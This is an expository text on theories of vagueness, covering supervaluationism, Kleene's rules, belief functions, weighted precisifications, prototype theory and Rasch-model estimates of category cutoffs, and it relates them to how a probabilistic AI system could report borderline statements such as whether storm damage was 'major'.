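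Compound statements can be true even when their parts are not. "The damage was major or it was not major" is supertrue of the 50 million storm, although neither part is supertrue by itself. Any cutoff up to 50 million makes the first part true, and any higher cutoff makes the second part true. "The damage was major and it was not major" is superfalse, since no cutoff makes both parts true.

The same method handles penumbral connections. Suppose one storm cost 45 million and another cost 50 million, and both are borderline cases of "major damage". "The cheaper storm did major damage and the costlier one did not" is superfalse, because no cutoff can be both at most 45 million and above 50 million. "The costlier storm did major damage and the cheaper one did not" is true for cutoffs above 45 million and up to 50 million and false for all others, so it is neither true nor false. Penumbral connections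 can also link different words. In one of Fine's examples, if sociology counts as a science, psychology must too.

In the sorites paradox, the premise that 1,000 dollars never makes the difference is superfalse, meaning false on every precisification, because each precisification has a cutoff somewhere. But the location of the cutoff varies between precisifications, so no particular step in the series is superfalse.

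### A true "or" with no true part

Many critics can't accept that "major or not major" is true when neither part is. Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, quotes Jamie Tappenden's description of such a critic, who stamps a foot, bangs the table and insists that EITHER one OR the other must be true. The complaint is stronger in the sorites paradox, where supervaluationists hold that it is true that some amount is major while 1,000 dollars less is not. If someone asks which amount, an epistemicist can reply that nobody knows, but a supervaluationist has to reply that no answer would be true.

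Fine uses a comparison with ambiguity to defend the claim that an "or" statement can be true when neither part is. Suppose John has gone fishing, and someone says "John went to the bank or he did not". The sentence is true whichever kind of bank the speaker means. But "John went to the bank" is false if she means the place that keeps money, and "John did not go to the bank" is false if she means the river's edge. So an "or" statement can be true on every reading although each part is false on some reading. The comparison makes this pattern intelligible, but the sorites result is still hard to believe. Fine admits that some of his logic is counterintuitive, and suggests that people accept the sorites premise partly because the amount at which it fails changes with how the vague word is made precise.

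Supervaluationists must also reject the principle that a sentence like "The damage was major" is true if and only if the damage was major, which Williamson used in his argument for a cutoff. Iacona's *Vagueness and Relative Truth* explains why. With a cutoff of 45 million, the 50 million storm did major damage. But "The damage was major" is still not supertrue, because other cutoffs make it false. So with this cutoff, the damage was major but the sentence is not true, and the principle fails. Rejecting the principle blocks Williamson's argument, but many people find the principle more obvious than any theory of vagueness.

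Iacona would keep the precisifications and drop supertruth. On his view, a vague sentence is true or false only relative to a precisification, and on each precisification a true "or" sentence has a true part. The drawback is that even "Damage of 2 billion dollars is major" is not simply true. Braun and Sider, who hold a similar view, say such sentences are approximately true. As Iacona and Iaquinto (2025) point out in *Quantitative supervaluationism*, Braun and Sider define approximate truth the way supervaluationists define supertruth.

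### Kleene's rules

Someone who wants every true "or" statement to have a true part can use the logician Stephen Kleene's rules. Under these rules, each statement is true, borderline or false, and the values combine by Zadeh's minimum and maximum rules, with borderline counting as 0.5. Kleene's rules therefore have the same trouble with penumbral connections as Zadeh's do.

| Statement about the 45 and 50 million storms | Supervaluationism | Kleene |
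|---|---|---|
| The dearer storm did major damage | Neither | Borderline |
| The dearer storm did major damage or it did not | True | Borderline |
| The dearer storm did major damage and the cheaper one did not | Neither | Borderline |
| The cheaper storm did major damage and the dearer one did not | False | Borderline |

Lawry (2015), in *Borderlines and Probabilities of Borderlines*, works out what a designer accepts by choosing supervaluations or Kleene's rules. He considers every way of assigning the three values that agrees with classical logic when all the parts are true or false. Such an assignment must be a supervaluation if it treats "not" as Kleene does, makes every classical logical truth true, and gives classically equivalent statements the same value. Kleene's rules follow from a different set of conditions. The most controversial is that joining two borderline statements with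 "and" or "or" always gives another borderline statement. The last row of the table is a good reason to reject this condition.

Kleene's rules are easier to compute, since they need only the values of the parts. Lawry proves that they agree with supervaluationism on statements that apply "not" only to simple parts and never contain the same part both with and without "not". The proof also requires that the precisifications allow every combination of verdicts on the borderline parts. "The damage was major and the response was slow" plausibly qualifies, because nothing about the meaning of "major" limits how one may sharpen "slow". The two storms don't meet this second condition, because no precisification makes the less costly one major and the costlier one not. A system that used Kleene's rules to save time would therefore need to identify which statements are connected.

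### Adding "definitely"

Supervaluationists can describe borderline cases by adding the word "definitely". "The damage was definitely major" is true if the damage is major on every precisification. The 50 million storm is borderline because its damage was neither definitely major nor definitely not major.

Without this word, supervaluationism agrees with classical logic about which conclusion follows from which premises. With it, some classical rules of inference fail. Suppose an argument is valid if supertrue premises guarantee a supertrue conclusion. Then "The damage was major, so it was definitely major" is valid. Three familiar rules turn this harmless argument into something unacceptable:

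- **Conditional proof** gives "If the damage was major, it was definitely major". For the 50 million storm, a cutoff of 45 million makes this false.
- **Contraposition** gives "The damage was not definitely major, so it was not major". That would make every borderline storm a storm without major damage.
- **Proof by cases** abolishes borderline cases. If the damage was major, it was definitely major, and if it was not, it was definitely not. Since it was major or not, it was definitely one or the other.

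Keefe proposes weaker rules. From the same argument, her version of conditional proof gives only "If the damage was definitely major, it was definitely major", which is trivial. But Varzi reports Brian Weatherson's objection that if the weaker rules replace the old ones everywhere, nobody can prove even "If the damage was major, it was major". A reasoning system might keep both sets and use the weaker set only when "definitely" or a similar word appears, though Varzi is unsure that this would work.

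Varzi prefers to redefine validity. He calls an argument locally valid if, on each precisification taken separately, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. The inference from "the damage was major" to "the damage was definitely major" then fails, because with a cutoff of 45 million the 50 million storm did major damage but not definitely major damage. The classical rules all survive. Williamson objects that supertruth then plays no part in validity, which is odd in a theory that equates truth with supertruth. Varzi replies that people often reason from premises that have no definite truth value. For example, someone who isn't sure exactly what "small" means can still say that if one thing is small, anything smaller is small too. Local validity seems the better choice for a machine as well, since the machine must be able to reason about the 50 million storm without first deciding whether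 the damage was major.

### Where does the gap begin?

The gap in the storm example has exact edges. "The damage was major" is supertrue at 60,000,000 dollars but not at 59,999,999. A theory meant to avoid one implausible boundary seems to have two, which conflicts with higher-order vagueness.

The usual reply is that "admissible" is vague too. One way of making it exact might allow cutoffs from 40 to 60 million, and another might allow only those from 42 to 58 million. Damage of 59 million is borderline on the wider range and definitely major on the narrower one, which makes it a borderline case of "borderline". Fine represents this by replacing the single set of precisifications with a set of such sets, then a set of those, without end.

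Varzi discusses the philosopher Delia Graff's argument that this reply conflicts with the inference from "P" to "definitely P". The argument starts at the bottom of a sorites series, with an amount that is not major.

1. By the inference, the lowest amount is definitely not major.
2. If the boundary is blurred, a definitely major amount can't come directly above one that is definitely not major. So the second-lowest amount is not definitely major.
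3. By the inference again, it is definitely not definitely major. If the boundary of "definitely major" is blurred as well, the third-lowest amount is not definitely definitely major.
4. Repeating these steps leads to the conclusion that the top amount is not "definitely ... definitely" major, for some long string of "definitely".
5. But the top amount is major, so the inference allows any number of "definitely"s in front of it.

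This contradiction gives supervaluationists another reason to adopt local validity, under which the inference from "P" to "definitely P" fails. They can then consistently say that the edges are blurred at every level. But a computer program can't store infinitely many levels, so at some level its designer would have to choose exact edges that nobody's use of the word supports.

### Two numbers instead of one

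When the cost is uncertain, a system can calculate the probability that "The damage was major" is supertrue and the probability that it is superfalse. The first is a lower bound on the statement's probability, and one minus the second is an upper bound. The difference between the bounds is the probability that the case is borderline.

Suppose the storm cost either 55 or 30 million, with equal probability. The statement is neither true nor false in the first case and superfalse in the second. Its probability of being supertrue is therefore 0 and its probability of being superfalse is 0.5, so the bounds are 0 and 0.5. The table compares this case with two storms for which the cutoff model gave the same result, using a flat distribution for the cutoff.

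| Cost of the storm | Lower bound | Upper bound | Cutoff model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 or 30 million, equally likely | 0 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 70 or 30 million, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exactly 50 million | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row the bounds are equal, so all the uncertainty is about the cost, and a survey would remove it. In the third row the bounds are as far apart as possible, and a survey would be useless.

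The bounds also change with evidence. With the prior used earlier (0.5 for a cost below 40 million, 0.3 for the borderline range and 0.2 for 60 million or more), they start at 0.2 and 0.5. After a reporter writes "major damage", they rise to 0.51 and 0.93.

Lower bounds do not add up as probabilities do. For the storm that cost 55 or 30 million, "major" has a lower bound of 0 and "not major" has a lower bound of 0.5, but "major or not major" has a lower bound of 1. Numbers like these form a belief function, which the statistician Glenn Shafer developed. A belief function spreads a total weight of 1 over sets of possibilities, and the belief in a statement is the combined weight of the sets in which every possibility makes it true. Dietz's *Vagueness and the Conceptual Role of Definite Truth* gives an example in which two possibilities each get a weight of 1/3 and the set containing both gets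 the remaining 1/3. If a statement holds in only one of the possibilities, belief in it is 1/3 and belief in its negation is 1/3, because the weight on the set containing both supports neither.

The same structure applies when a storm is equally likely to have cost 30, 50 or 70 million. The 70 million case supports "major", the 30 million case supports "not major", and the 50 million case supports only "major or not major". When a belief function describes incomplete evidence, more evidence may shift the undivided weight to one side. Here no evidence about what "major" means or what the storm cost would shift it, because the weight belongs to a case known to be borderline. The philosopher Hartry Field goes further and holds that rational degrees of belief in vague statements should work like this.

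Lawry's version, the belief pair, can also represent uncertainty about where the gap begins and ends. The lower number is the probability that a statement is true, and the upper number is the probability that it is not false. Lawry (2014), in *Probability, Fuzziness and Borderline Cases*, explains the two standards with a witness who tells a court that a suspect is short. At some heights nobody could fault her, and at others she might be charged with perjury. In between, she could be faulted but would not risk a charge. The lower number is the probability that nobody could fault her, and the upper number is the probability that she would not risk a charge.

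Suppose the borderline range for "major" is equally likely to be 40 to 60 million or 45 to 55 million. Damage of 57 million is borderline on the wider range and major on the narrower one, so its belief pair is 0.5 and 1. If borderline statements count as half true, the midpoint, 0.75, is also the expected truth value that Smith recommended as a degree of belief.

Lawry found that if statements follow Kleene's rules and the only uncertainty is about how wide the gap is, the midpoints exactly follow the minimum and maximum rules of Zadeh's fuzzy logic. For example, "Damage of 43 million is major" is borderline on the wider range and false on the narrower one, so its midpoint is 0.25. The midpoint for 57 million is 0.75. "Damage of 57 million is major and damage of 43 million is major" is also borderline on the wider range and false on the narrower one, so its midpoint is 0.25, the smaller of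 the two. Zadeh's rules can therefore arise from ordinary probabilities, but they still give "Damage of 57 million is major and it is not major" a midpoint of 0.25, whereas using supervaluations instead of Kleene's rules would give it 0.

The Scientist AI could report such bounds without giving up its two-valued variables. One variable could stand for "Every admissible cutoff makes 'the damage was major' true", and another for "Every admissible cutoff makes 'the damage was major' false". But "admissible" is itself vague, so these statements would also be borderline near the edges of the gap.

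### Weighing the precisifications

With a fixed gap from 40 to 60 million, the bounds treat all borderline amounts alike. Damage known to be 41 million and damage known to be 59 million both get a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, although the second is much closer to being clearly major. To capture this difference, David Lewis in 1970 and the philosopher Hans Kamp in 1975 suggested measuring the share of precisifications that make the statement true, rather than asking only whether they all agree. Iacona and Iaquinto develop this idea as "quantitative supervaluationism". Each precisification gets a weight, the weights sum to 1, and the value of a statement is the total weight of the precisifications that make it true.

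If the weight is spread evenly from 40 to 60 million, the cutoffs up to 55 million carry 15/20 of it, so "Damage of 55 million is major" gets 0.75. The cutoff model gave the same answer because both methods add up the shares assigned to cutoffs at or below the damage. They would also agree if the distribution were uneven. They agree on compound statements too, because each compound statement is true at the same cutoffs in both methods. Iacona and Iaquinto prove that the weighted values always obey the laws of probability.

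The two views differ on whether one of the cutoffs is the right one. An epistemicist thinks one is, so the weights express how strongly the evidence favors each cutoff, and a statement with a weight of 0.9 may still be false. A supervaluationist who thinks none is right can read the weights in two ways. They may measure how well each cutoff fits the meaning of the word, so that 0.75 is a degree of truth. Or they may measure how reasonable it is to accept the sentence, with no further fact about whether it is true, which is close to Lassiter's probabilities over precise languages. On either reading, 0.75 does not mean that someone who calls the damage major has a 75 percent chance of being right.

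Lewis and Kamp wanted to use the weights to explain comparisons, so that David is braver than Saul if "David is brave" is truer than "Saul is brave". Williamson objected that "Saul is brave, but David is braver" could then never be completely true, because "Saul is brave" would have to be less than completely true. Iacona and Iaquinto reply that the theory doesn't need this account of comparisons. For example, damage of 2 billion dollars is greater than damage of 1 billion, but every precisification counts both as major, so both statements get the full weight of 1. This reply answers Williamson's objection, but it gives up the explanation of comparisons that Lewis and Kamp wanted.

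Weights also make the edges of the gap less sharp. If cutoffs near 40 and 60 million get very little weight, the value of "The damage was major" gradually approaches 0 as the damage falls toward 40 million and 1 as it rises toward 60 million. But the weights are exact numbers, and Iacona and Iaquinto concede that using weights does not solve the problem of higher-order vagueness.

### Weaker logics

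Supervaluationists still have to reject the claim that no sharp cutoff exists. Many people want to assert that claim together with the plain facts that the top amount in the series is major and the bottom one is not. These claims contradict each other in classical logic, so anyone who asserts all three needs a weaker logic. *Vagueness and the Connectives* (Holliday 2024) compares several such logics.

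The three claims still contradict each other in intuitionistic logic, which does not accept "P or not P" as a general law. Its advantage is that someone can reject the claim that there is no sharp cutoff without having to accept that there is one.

Fine has more recently proposed a "compatibility logic" in which all three claims can be true together. It gives up "major or not major" as a law, which his 1975 theory was designed to keep. Orthologic, which the mathematicians Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann discovered while studying quantum mechanics, also makes the claims consistent. It keeps "major or not major" but gives up the distributive law. For the two storms, this law lets us infer from "The costlier storm did major damage or it did not, and the less costly one did or did not" that one of the four combinations of verdicts holds. For a whole sorites series, the same inference implies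 that one of the complete sets of verdicts holds. Every set that gets the two ends right contains a sharp cutoff, so blocking the inference avoids having to accept one.

Holliday also considers "fundamental logic", which gives up both principles. He doubts the distributive law because of how the word "might" behaves. "It's raining and it might not be raining" sounds like a contradiction. If it is one, classical reasoning by cases would take us from "It might be raining, and either it is or it isn't" to "It is raining", which is absurd. A logic for ordinary language may therefore have to be weaker than classical logic even where nothing is vague.

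Changing the logic of a system like the Scientist AI would be a much larger step than having it report two numbers. Classical logic holds in each of its possible worlds, so once the two ends of a sorites series are settled, the claim that the series has no sharp cutoff gets probability 0, whatever prior the designers choose.

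## What about terms that have typical examples but no scale?

Every calculation so far has been about where a storm becomes "major" on a scale of dollars. Suppose the reporter writes instead that the storm wrecked 40 vehicles, and her list includes a mobility scooter and a skateboard. Surveyors could weigh, measure and price both objects without learning whether they are vehicles. An airliner and a bicycle are both vehicles, so no cutoff in size, speed or price could define the word. "Bird" and "weapon" have no scale either, and at least "vehicle" and "weapon" have borderline cases. *A probabilistic threshold model* (Verheyen, Hampton and Storms, 2010) cites an experiment in which 52 percent of people said that a parachute is a vehicle and 48 percent said that it is not.

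The psychologist Eleanor Rosch proposed in the 1970s that people represent such categories by their best examples, called prototypes, rather than by definitions. A thing belongs to the category if it resembles the prototype closely enough. Typicality measures how good an example something is. *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) reports that people process typical items faster, learn them sooner and remember them better. Similarity to a prototype might therefore provide the scale that "vehicle" lacks.

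### Untypical but certain members

Some clear members of a category are more typical than others, but all of them fully belong to it. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, but both are birds, and almost everyone classifies them that way. Shades of crimson are less typically red than shades of scarlet, but they are still fully red.

A system that treated typicality as degree of truth would therefore make mistakes about cases that are not borderline. If it rated penguins at 0.6 as examples of birds, it would score "A penguin is a bird" as only 0.6 true, and would have less than full confidence that a law protecting all birds covers penguins. Poison is presumably a less typical weapon than a gun, so a guardrail built this way would have less confidence that a rule against supplying weapons covers poison. The same mistake occurs with things that clearly fall outside a category. Hampton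 points out that if being a physical object is part of the prototype of furniture, a mountain is more typical furniture than the smell of roses, but it doesn't follow that a mountain is furniture to some tiny degree.

Probability density is also a poor test of whether a general word such as "animal" applies. Emerson proposes representing a word as a region of space, or as a classifier that takes a thing as input and outputs whether the word applies to it. Either can include both penguins and robins.

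### The striped apple

In 1981 the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued that prototypes also combine in a way that fuzzy rules cannot reproduce. An apple with bold, even stripes might score 0.4 as an example of an apple, because most apples look different, and 0.8 as an example of something striped. As an example of a striped apple it is nearly perfect, so it might score 0.95. Zadeh's minimum rule gives "striped apple" 0.4, multiplication gives 0.32, and Łukasiewicz's rule gives 0.2. No other fuzzy "and" can produce 0.95 either, because none gives a compound a higher value than either of its parts. Hampton cites later experiments that found the effect with red apples.

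However, the 0.4 measures typicality. The striped apple is an apple, so a degree theorist can give "It is an apple" a degree of 1, "It is striped" 0.8 and "It is a striped apple" 0.8 without breaking the fuzzy rules. The example refutes those rules combined with the assumption that typicality is degree of truth. A degree theorist who separates the two can accept the example. Osherson and Smith's other main complaint, that fuzzy logic makes some contradictions half true, does not depend on equating truth with typicality.

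Kamp and Partee (1995), in *Prototype theory and compositionality*, blamed most of these problems on fuzzy logic and replaced it with supervaluations. They kept Kamp's earlier idea that an item's degree of membership is the share of precisifications that include it, but admitted only precisifications that respect similarity to the prototype. A precisification that counts a skateboard as a vehicle must also count anything more similar to the prototype.

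The restriction matters because without it every borderline item would get the same degree. Suppose a mobility scooter, a skateboard and a wheelbarrow are the only borderline vehicles, in that order of similarity to the prototype. There are eight ways to sort them into vehicles and non-vehicles, and each item is a vehicle in four, so all three get 0.5. Only four of these sortings follow the order of similarity: the vehicles are none of the items, the scooter alone, the scooter and the skateboard, or all three. Under the restriction, the scooter gets 0.75, the skateboard 0.5 and the wheelbarrow 0.25, while "The scooter is a vehicle and it is not" still gets 0.

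Supervaluations do not explain the striped apple, though. Every precisification that makes something a striped apple also makes it an apple, so "striped apple" can't be true of it on a larger share of precisifications than "apple" is. Kamp and Partee concluded that typicality and membership need separate accounts.

### Hampton's single dimension

Hampton objects that Kamp and Partee's account requires an ordering of borderline cases, which it cannot provide for terms like "fruit". Height orders people for "tall", but "fruit" has no such scale. People accept tomatoes and avocados as fruit more often than pumpkins or olives, and the only plausible explanation is that tomatoes and avocados are more similar to typical fruit. Membership would then depend on the same similarity that produces typicality.

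The borderline cases of such terms are also ordered more loosely than a set of strict precisifications implies. When people judged pairs of colors on the border between blue and purple, they violated the expected order only 8 times in nearly 6,000 trials. But in an unpublished study by Hampton, people's verdicts on two borderline items of a category such as fruit were effectively independent. A system can therefore infer with certainty that if damage of 50 million dollars counts as "major", damage of 55 million does too, but it can't predict with the same confidence that someone who accepts an olive as a "fruit" will also accept an avocado.

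In Hampton's model, typicality and membership both depend on the same similarity scale. Typicality keeps rising with similarity, while membership stays at 0 for very dissimilar things, rises through a borderline region, and then stays at 1. He compares this to the notes on a piano. The two highest notes are both clearly "high", although one is higher, and nobody would infer from that difference that people classify notes by something other than pitch.

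He gives a formula for a smooth curve of this kind. Suppose similarity runs from 0 to 10 and the borderline region runs from 4 to 8. Membership is 2 × ((similarity − 4)/4)² from 4 to the midpoint of 6, and 1 − 2 × ((8 − similarity)/4)² from 6 to 8. An item at 5 has a membership of 0.125 and an item at 7 has 0.875. A penguin at 8.5 and a robin at 9.5 are above the region, so both have 1. The curve has no corners at 4 and 8, but the formula still needs those two numbers. Hampton replies that the ends of the region are as vague as its middle and that his theory doesn't require exact values for them.

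He reanalyzed judgements that other researchers had collected on 482 items in 17 categories. As average typicality rose, the share of people who accepted an item followed an S-shaped curve much like the one his model predicts. This shows that one dimension can account for both typicality and acceptance, which answers Osherson and Smith's claim that it can't. It does not show that the share of people who accept an item is the degree to which their verdict is true.

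People's judgements about compound categories also don't follow from their graded judgements about the parts. In another of Hampton's experiments, no one thought a mushroom was a fruit and 60 percent thought it was a vegetable, yet everyone put it among "fruits or vegetables". Zadeh's maximum rule predicts 60 percent, and so does probability, since the chance that at least one of two things holds can't exceed the sum of their chances. Hampton suggests that people merge the two prototypes into a broader one, like that of a greengrocer's stock. If so, they were judging membership in that broader category, and a system shouldn't treat their answers as measuring the truth of an "or" statement.

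### Dividing a space of similarities

Kamp and Partee conceded that their account leaves the exact degrees open. One way to determine them is to use the geometry of a conceptual space, an idea from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. Each point in the space is a possible combination of qualities, such as hue, brightness and saturation, and the distance between two points measures how dissimilar they are. Researchers usually construct the space from people's similarity ratings. Each point belongs to the concept whose prototype is nearest.

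If each concept has a single prototype, the boundary between concepts is infinitely thin, so almost any change to a borderline shade would make it a clear case. In *What is Graded Membership?*, Decock and Douven combine conceptual spaces with results on typicality to give a procedure for determining degrees of membership. Douven, Wenmackers and colleagues (2017) explain in *Measuring Graded Membership* that many shades are equally good candidates for the best example of blue. Each way of picking one best blue, one best green and so on divides the space differently, and a shade's degree of blueness is the share of these divisions that put it on the blue side.

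Suppose positions on a line from green to blue run from 0 to 100, the best greens are at 10 and 20, and the best blues are at 60 and 70. Pairing each green with each blue and placing a boundary halfway between them gives boundaries at 35, 40, 40 and 45. A shade at 42 is on the blue side of three of the four boundaries, so it is blue to degree 0.75.

Douven and colleagues tested the account in three experiments. They located the typical blues and greens, calculated how blue or green the shades in between should be, and compared these predictions with people's judgements. The results supported the account. However, colors suit it unusually well, because color space is well studied and blue has green as a neighbor. For "vehicle", it is less obvious which prototypes lie on the other side of the boundary, because things that are not vehicles have no best example. The account also needs a definite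 set of best examples, and usage may not determine which shades belong in it, just as it does not determine where blue ends.

### An uncertain distance

A model by Lawry and the computer scientist Yongchuan Tang needs no neighboring concept. *Imprecise Probabilities from Imprecise Descriptions of Real Numbers* (Lawry, González-Rodríguez and Tang, 2009) states that a word applies to a thing if the thing's distance d from the nearest prototype is no more than a cutoff ε, whose value is uncertain. The degree to which the word is appropriate is the probability that ε is at least d.

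Suppose cars, buses and trucks are the prototypes of "vehicle", and ε is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 8. If something is at a distance d between 4 and 8 from the prototypes, the probability that it counts as a vehicle is (8 − d)/(8 − 4).

| Object | Distance from nearest prototype | Probability that "vehicle" applies |
|---|---|---|
| Van | 1 | 1 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 1 |
| Mobility scooter | 5 | 0.75 |
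| Skateboard | 7 | 0.25 |
| Garden chair | 10 | 0 |

The bicycle is less typical than the van but just as certainly a vehicle. Compound statements work as they did with θ. "The scooter is a vehicle and the skateboard is not" has a probability of 0.5, because ε must lie between 5 and 7 for it to be true. The reverse has a probability of 0. If a truthful reporter who shares the system's distances calls the skateboard a vehicle, her cutoff must be at least 7, so she would count the scooter too.

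The model also handles words that tighten or loosen a term. *A Label Semantics Approach to Linguistic Hedges* (2016) gives "very tall" a narrower cutoff that depends on the cutoff for "tall". If adding "strictly speaking" to "a vehicle" halves ε, the new cutoff lies between 2 and 4, and the bicycle's probability falls to 0.5.

Lawry and colleagues say speakers find it useful to assume that everyone shares conventions about when words apply, although such conventions may not exist in any formal sense. They call this assumption the "epistemic stance" and contrast it with Williamson's view that the boundary is real. They do not claim that ε has a correct value.

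Distance from a typical example is also harder to measure. Surveyors can measure the cost of a storm without asking anyone what "major" means, but no instrument measures how far a skateboard is from a car. The system must infer that distance from what people find similar, so both the scale and the cutoff depend on human judgement.

### Estimating the scale and the cutoffs together

Verheyen and colleagues estimated both from yes-or-no answers. They used the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for aptitude tests. In a test, the model places people and questions on one scale, and a person will probably answer a question correctly if her ability is well above its difficulty. For categories, it places item *i* at a position β_i, interpreted as similarity to the category, and gives person *p* a cutoff θ_p:

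P(person *p* accepts item *i*) = e^(α(β_i − θ_p)) / (1 + e^(α(β_i − θ_p)))

α sets how steeply the probability rises. With α = 1, someone accepts an item at her cutoff half the time, an item one unit above it 73 percent of the time, and one three units above it 95 percent of the time. Unlike the cutoffs in Hampton's original theory, this one doesn't determine her answer, so she may answer differently on another day even if her cutoff hasn't changed.

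The data came from 250 psychology students in Leuven, who judged 24 items in each of eight categories: fruits, vegetables, fish, insects, furniture, tools, sciences and sports. Another 40 students rated how typical each item was, from 1 to 7. These ratings were not used to fit the model, but the estimated positions correlated with them at 0.94 to 0.98 in every category. This is good evidence that the scale measures similarity.

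The model also predicted how often people would disagree with the majority verdict on an item:

| Typicality of the item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed disagreement | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Predicted disagreement | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

A version with a single cutoff for everyone did worse. It predicted that people would contradict themselves as often as they contradict one another, but earlier studies had found that they contradict themselves less often.

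To check the model's fit, Verheyen and colleagues used the fitted model to generate 100 artificial sets of answers for each category and counted how many fitted worse than the real answers. About half should fit worse if the real answers are like those the model generates. The share ranged from 0.46 to 0.76 across categories. A more flexible model, with a separate steepness for each item, produced shares from 0.81 to 0.96, which they took as a sign that it was fitting chance variation in the sample. However, two of three standard comparisons favored the flexible model in all eight categories, so the choice between the two is not clear-cut.

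People who were strict about one category tended to be strict about others, but the correlations between their cutoffs were moderate at most. The highest, for furniture and tools, was 0.34. A system that has learned how generously a reporter uses "tool" therefore has only weak evidence about how generously she uses "furniture".

### When the weights are uncertain too

The Rasch model assumes that everyone orders the items in the same way, which is doubtful for a word such as "sport". Someone thinking of competition will count chess as a sport before hiking, while someone thinking of exertion will do the opposite. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, therefore looked for groups that order the items differently, and let people within each group have different cutoffs. The groups they found in data on eight categories emphasized different attributes.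 Verheyen and Storms call the difference between groups ambiguity and the difference within a group vagueness, whereas Égré counts the choice of weights as a source of vagueness too.

The term "healthy" is an example of how the weights matter. Suppose health depends only on physical and mental condition, each scored from 0 to 1, and a person is healthy if the weighted average of the two scores is at least 0.6. Ana scores 0.9 for physical condition and 0.4 for mental condition, while Ben scores 0.5 and 0.8. One group of speakers gives physical condition a weight of 0.7, and an equally large group gives it 0.3.

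| Weight on physical condition | Ana's average | Ben's average | Who is healthy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.59 | Ana only |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.71 | Ben only |

Even with the cutoff fixed at 0.6, "Ana is healthy" and "Ben is healthy" each get a probability of 0.5. Ana and Ben have no fixed ranking, as two storms ranked by cost do, because each is healthier than the other on one of the weightings. Some statements are still logically linked. If Cara scores 0.95 and 0.5, higher than Ana on both measures, then she is healthy on every weighting on which Ana is healthy.

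A system that averaged the weights would use 0.5, which gives Ana and Ben 0.65 each. It would report that both are healthy, although each group of speakers says that only one of them is. A system that kept the two weightings separate would give "Ana and Ben are both healthy" a probability of 0.

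## What probability should a fully informed predictor report for a borderline statement?

Suppose a system has learned everything that people's use of the word "major" can teach it, and surveyors then put the storm's damage at exactly 50 million dollars. A user asks how probable it is that the damage was major. Nothing is left to find out about the storm, but philosophers still disagree about what the system should answer. Some would report 0.5. Others would report 0 for both "The damage was major" and "The damage was not major." Still others think the answer should not be an ordinary probability.

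### A number in the middle

Williamson describes borderline cases as "just cases of unavoidable ignorance". If he is right, the system should report the probability that θ is 50 million or less, which is 0.5 under the flat distribution. The negation also has probability 0.5.

Andrew Bacon reaches a similar number by a different argument in *Vagueness and Thought* (2018). Suppose we know that Harry has exactly 30,000 hairs and is a borderline case of "bald". It seems reasonable to be about half confident that he is bald. But if "Harry is bald" expressed something precise, a complete precise description of Harry would settle it, and our confidence should be 0 or 1. Bacon infers that the sentence expresses a vague proposition, which such a description leaves open. He keeps classical logic and the ordinary laws of probability for vague propositions, so the arithmetic for the storm example is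 the same as an epistemicist's.

### Half-belief that does not multiply

Stephen Schiffer argued in *The Things We Mean* (2003) that half-believing a borderline statement is a different state of mind from doubting an ordinary fact. Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, illustrates the difference with a line of soldiers marching past in order of height, tallest first. As they get shorter, we become less confident that they are tall, even though we can see them properly. We can naturally say that the later soldiers are less likely to be over 5 feet 10 inches, but it would be odd to say that they are less *likely* to be tall.

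Schiffer's main evidence is how confident people are in statements joined with "and". Suppose someone plucks out Tom Cruise's hairs one by one while he puts on weight, until he is borderline bald and borderline fat. Nobody has weighed him or counted his hairs. If we are 0.6 confident that he weighs more than 220 pounds, and 0.6 confident that he has fewer than 7,000 hairs, we should be only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 confident of both, assuming the two are independent. But someone who hesitantly accepts that he is fat, and hesitantly accepts that he is bald, can apparently accept "He is fat and bald" with no more hesitation.

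In *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, MacFarlane gives an example with two coins. If both are fair, the probability that the first lands heads and the second lands tails is 0.25. But if the first is borderline shiny and the second borderline old, it does not seem irrational to half-believe that the first is shiny and the second is old. Wright points out that this threatens epistemicism, the view that borderline cases are a matter of ignorance. On that view, combining vague statements should lower our confidence just as combining precise ones does. An epistemicist who is 0.5 confident in each of ten unconnected borderline statements should be about 0.001 confident that all ten are true.

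An epistemicist could reply that the statements are connected, because a language with a lenient cutoff for "bald" might also have a lenient cutoff for "fat". If the two cutoffs always moved together, the probability that both statements are true would stay at 0.5. But among the Leuven students, the highest correlation between cutoffs for two categories was 0.34. If two cutoffs followed bell curves with that correlation, two statements with a probability of 0.5 each would have a joint probability of about 0.31, which is much closer to 0.25 than to 0.5. A better reply may be that the intuition concerns what people are willing to say. Someone might call the man fat and bald because the description is close enough, without having any view about its probability.

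Schiffer's positive account is also incomplete. He proposed that vagueness-related beliefs combine by the minimum and maximum rules, which brings back the half-true contradiction. To cover people who are unsure of the facts, he gave each person an ordinary belief and a vagueness-related belief in a statement, and the same pair for its negation. He required these four numbers to sum to 1, but MacFarlane found a case where they don't. John gives a probability of 0.3 to Frank having 37 hairs, 0.3 to 18 hairs, 0.2 to none and 0.2 to 5,000. His vagueness-related belief that Frank is bald would be 0.5 if he knew the number was 37, and 0.8 if he knew it was 18. He therefore has a vagueness-related belief of 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.39 that Frank is bald and 0.21 that he is not, plus an ordinary belief of 0.2 each way. MacFarlane sets up a similar case about Mary's height. For "Frank is bald and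 Mary is tall", Schiffer's rules then give 0.26, 0.21, 0.06 and 0.44, which add up to 0.97.

The total returns to 1 if John applies the minimum rule separately to each combination of hair count and height, then averages the results. But that is how one calculates Smith's expected truth value, so it is no longer clear what a second kind of belief adds to degrees of truth.

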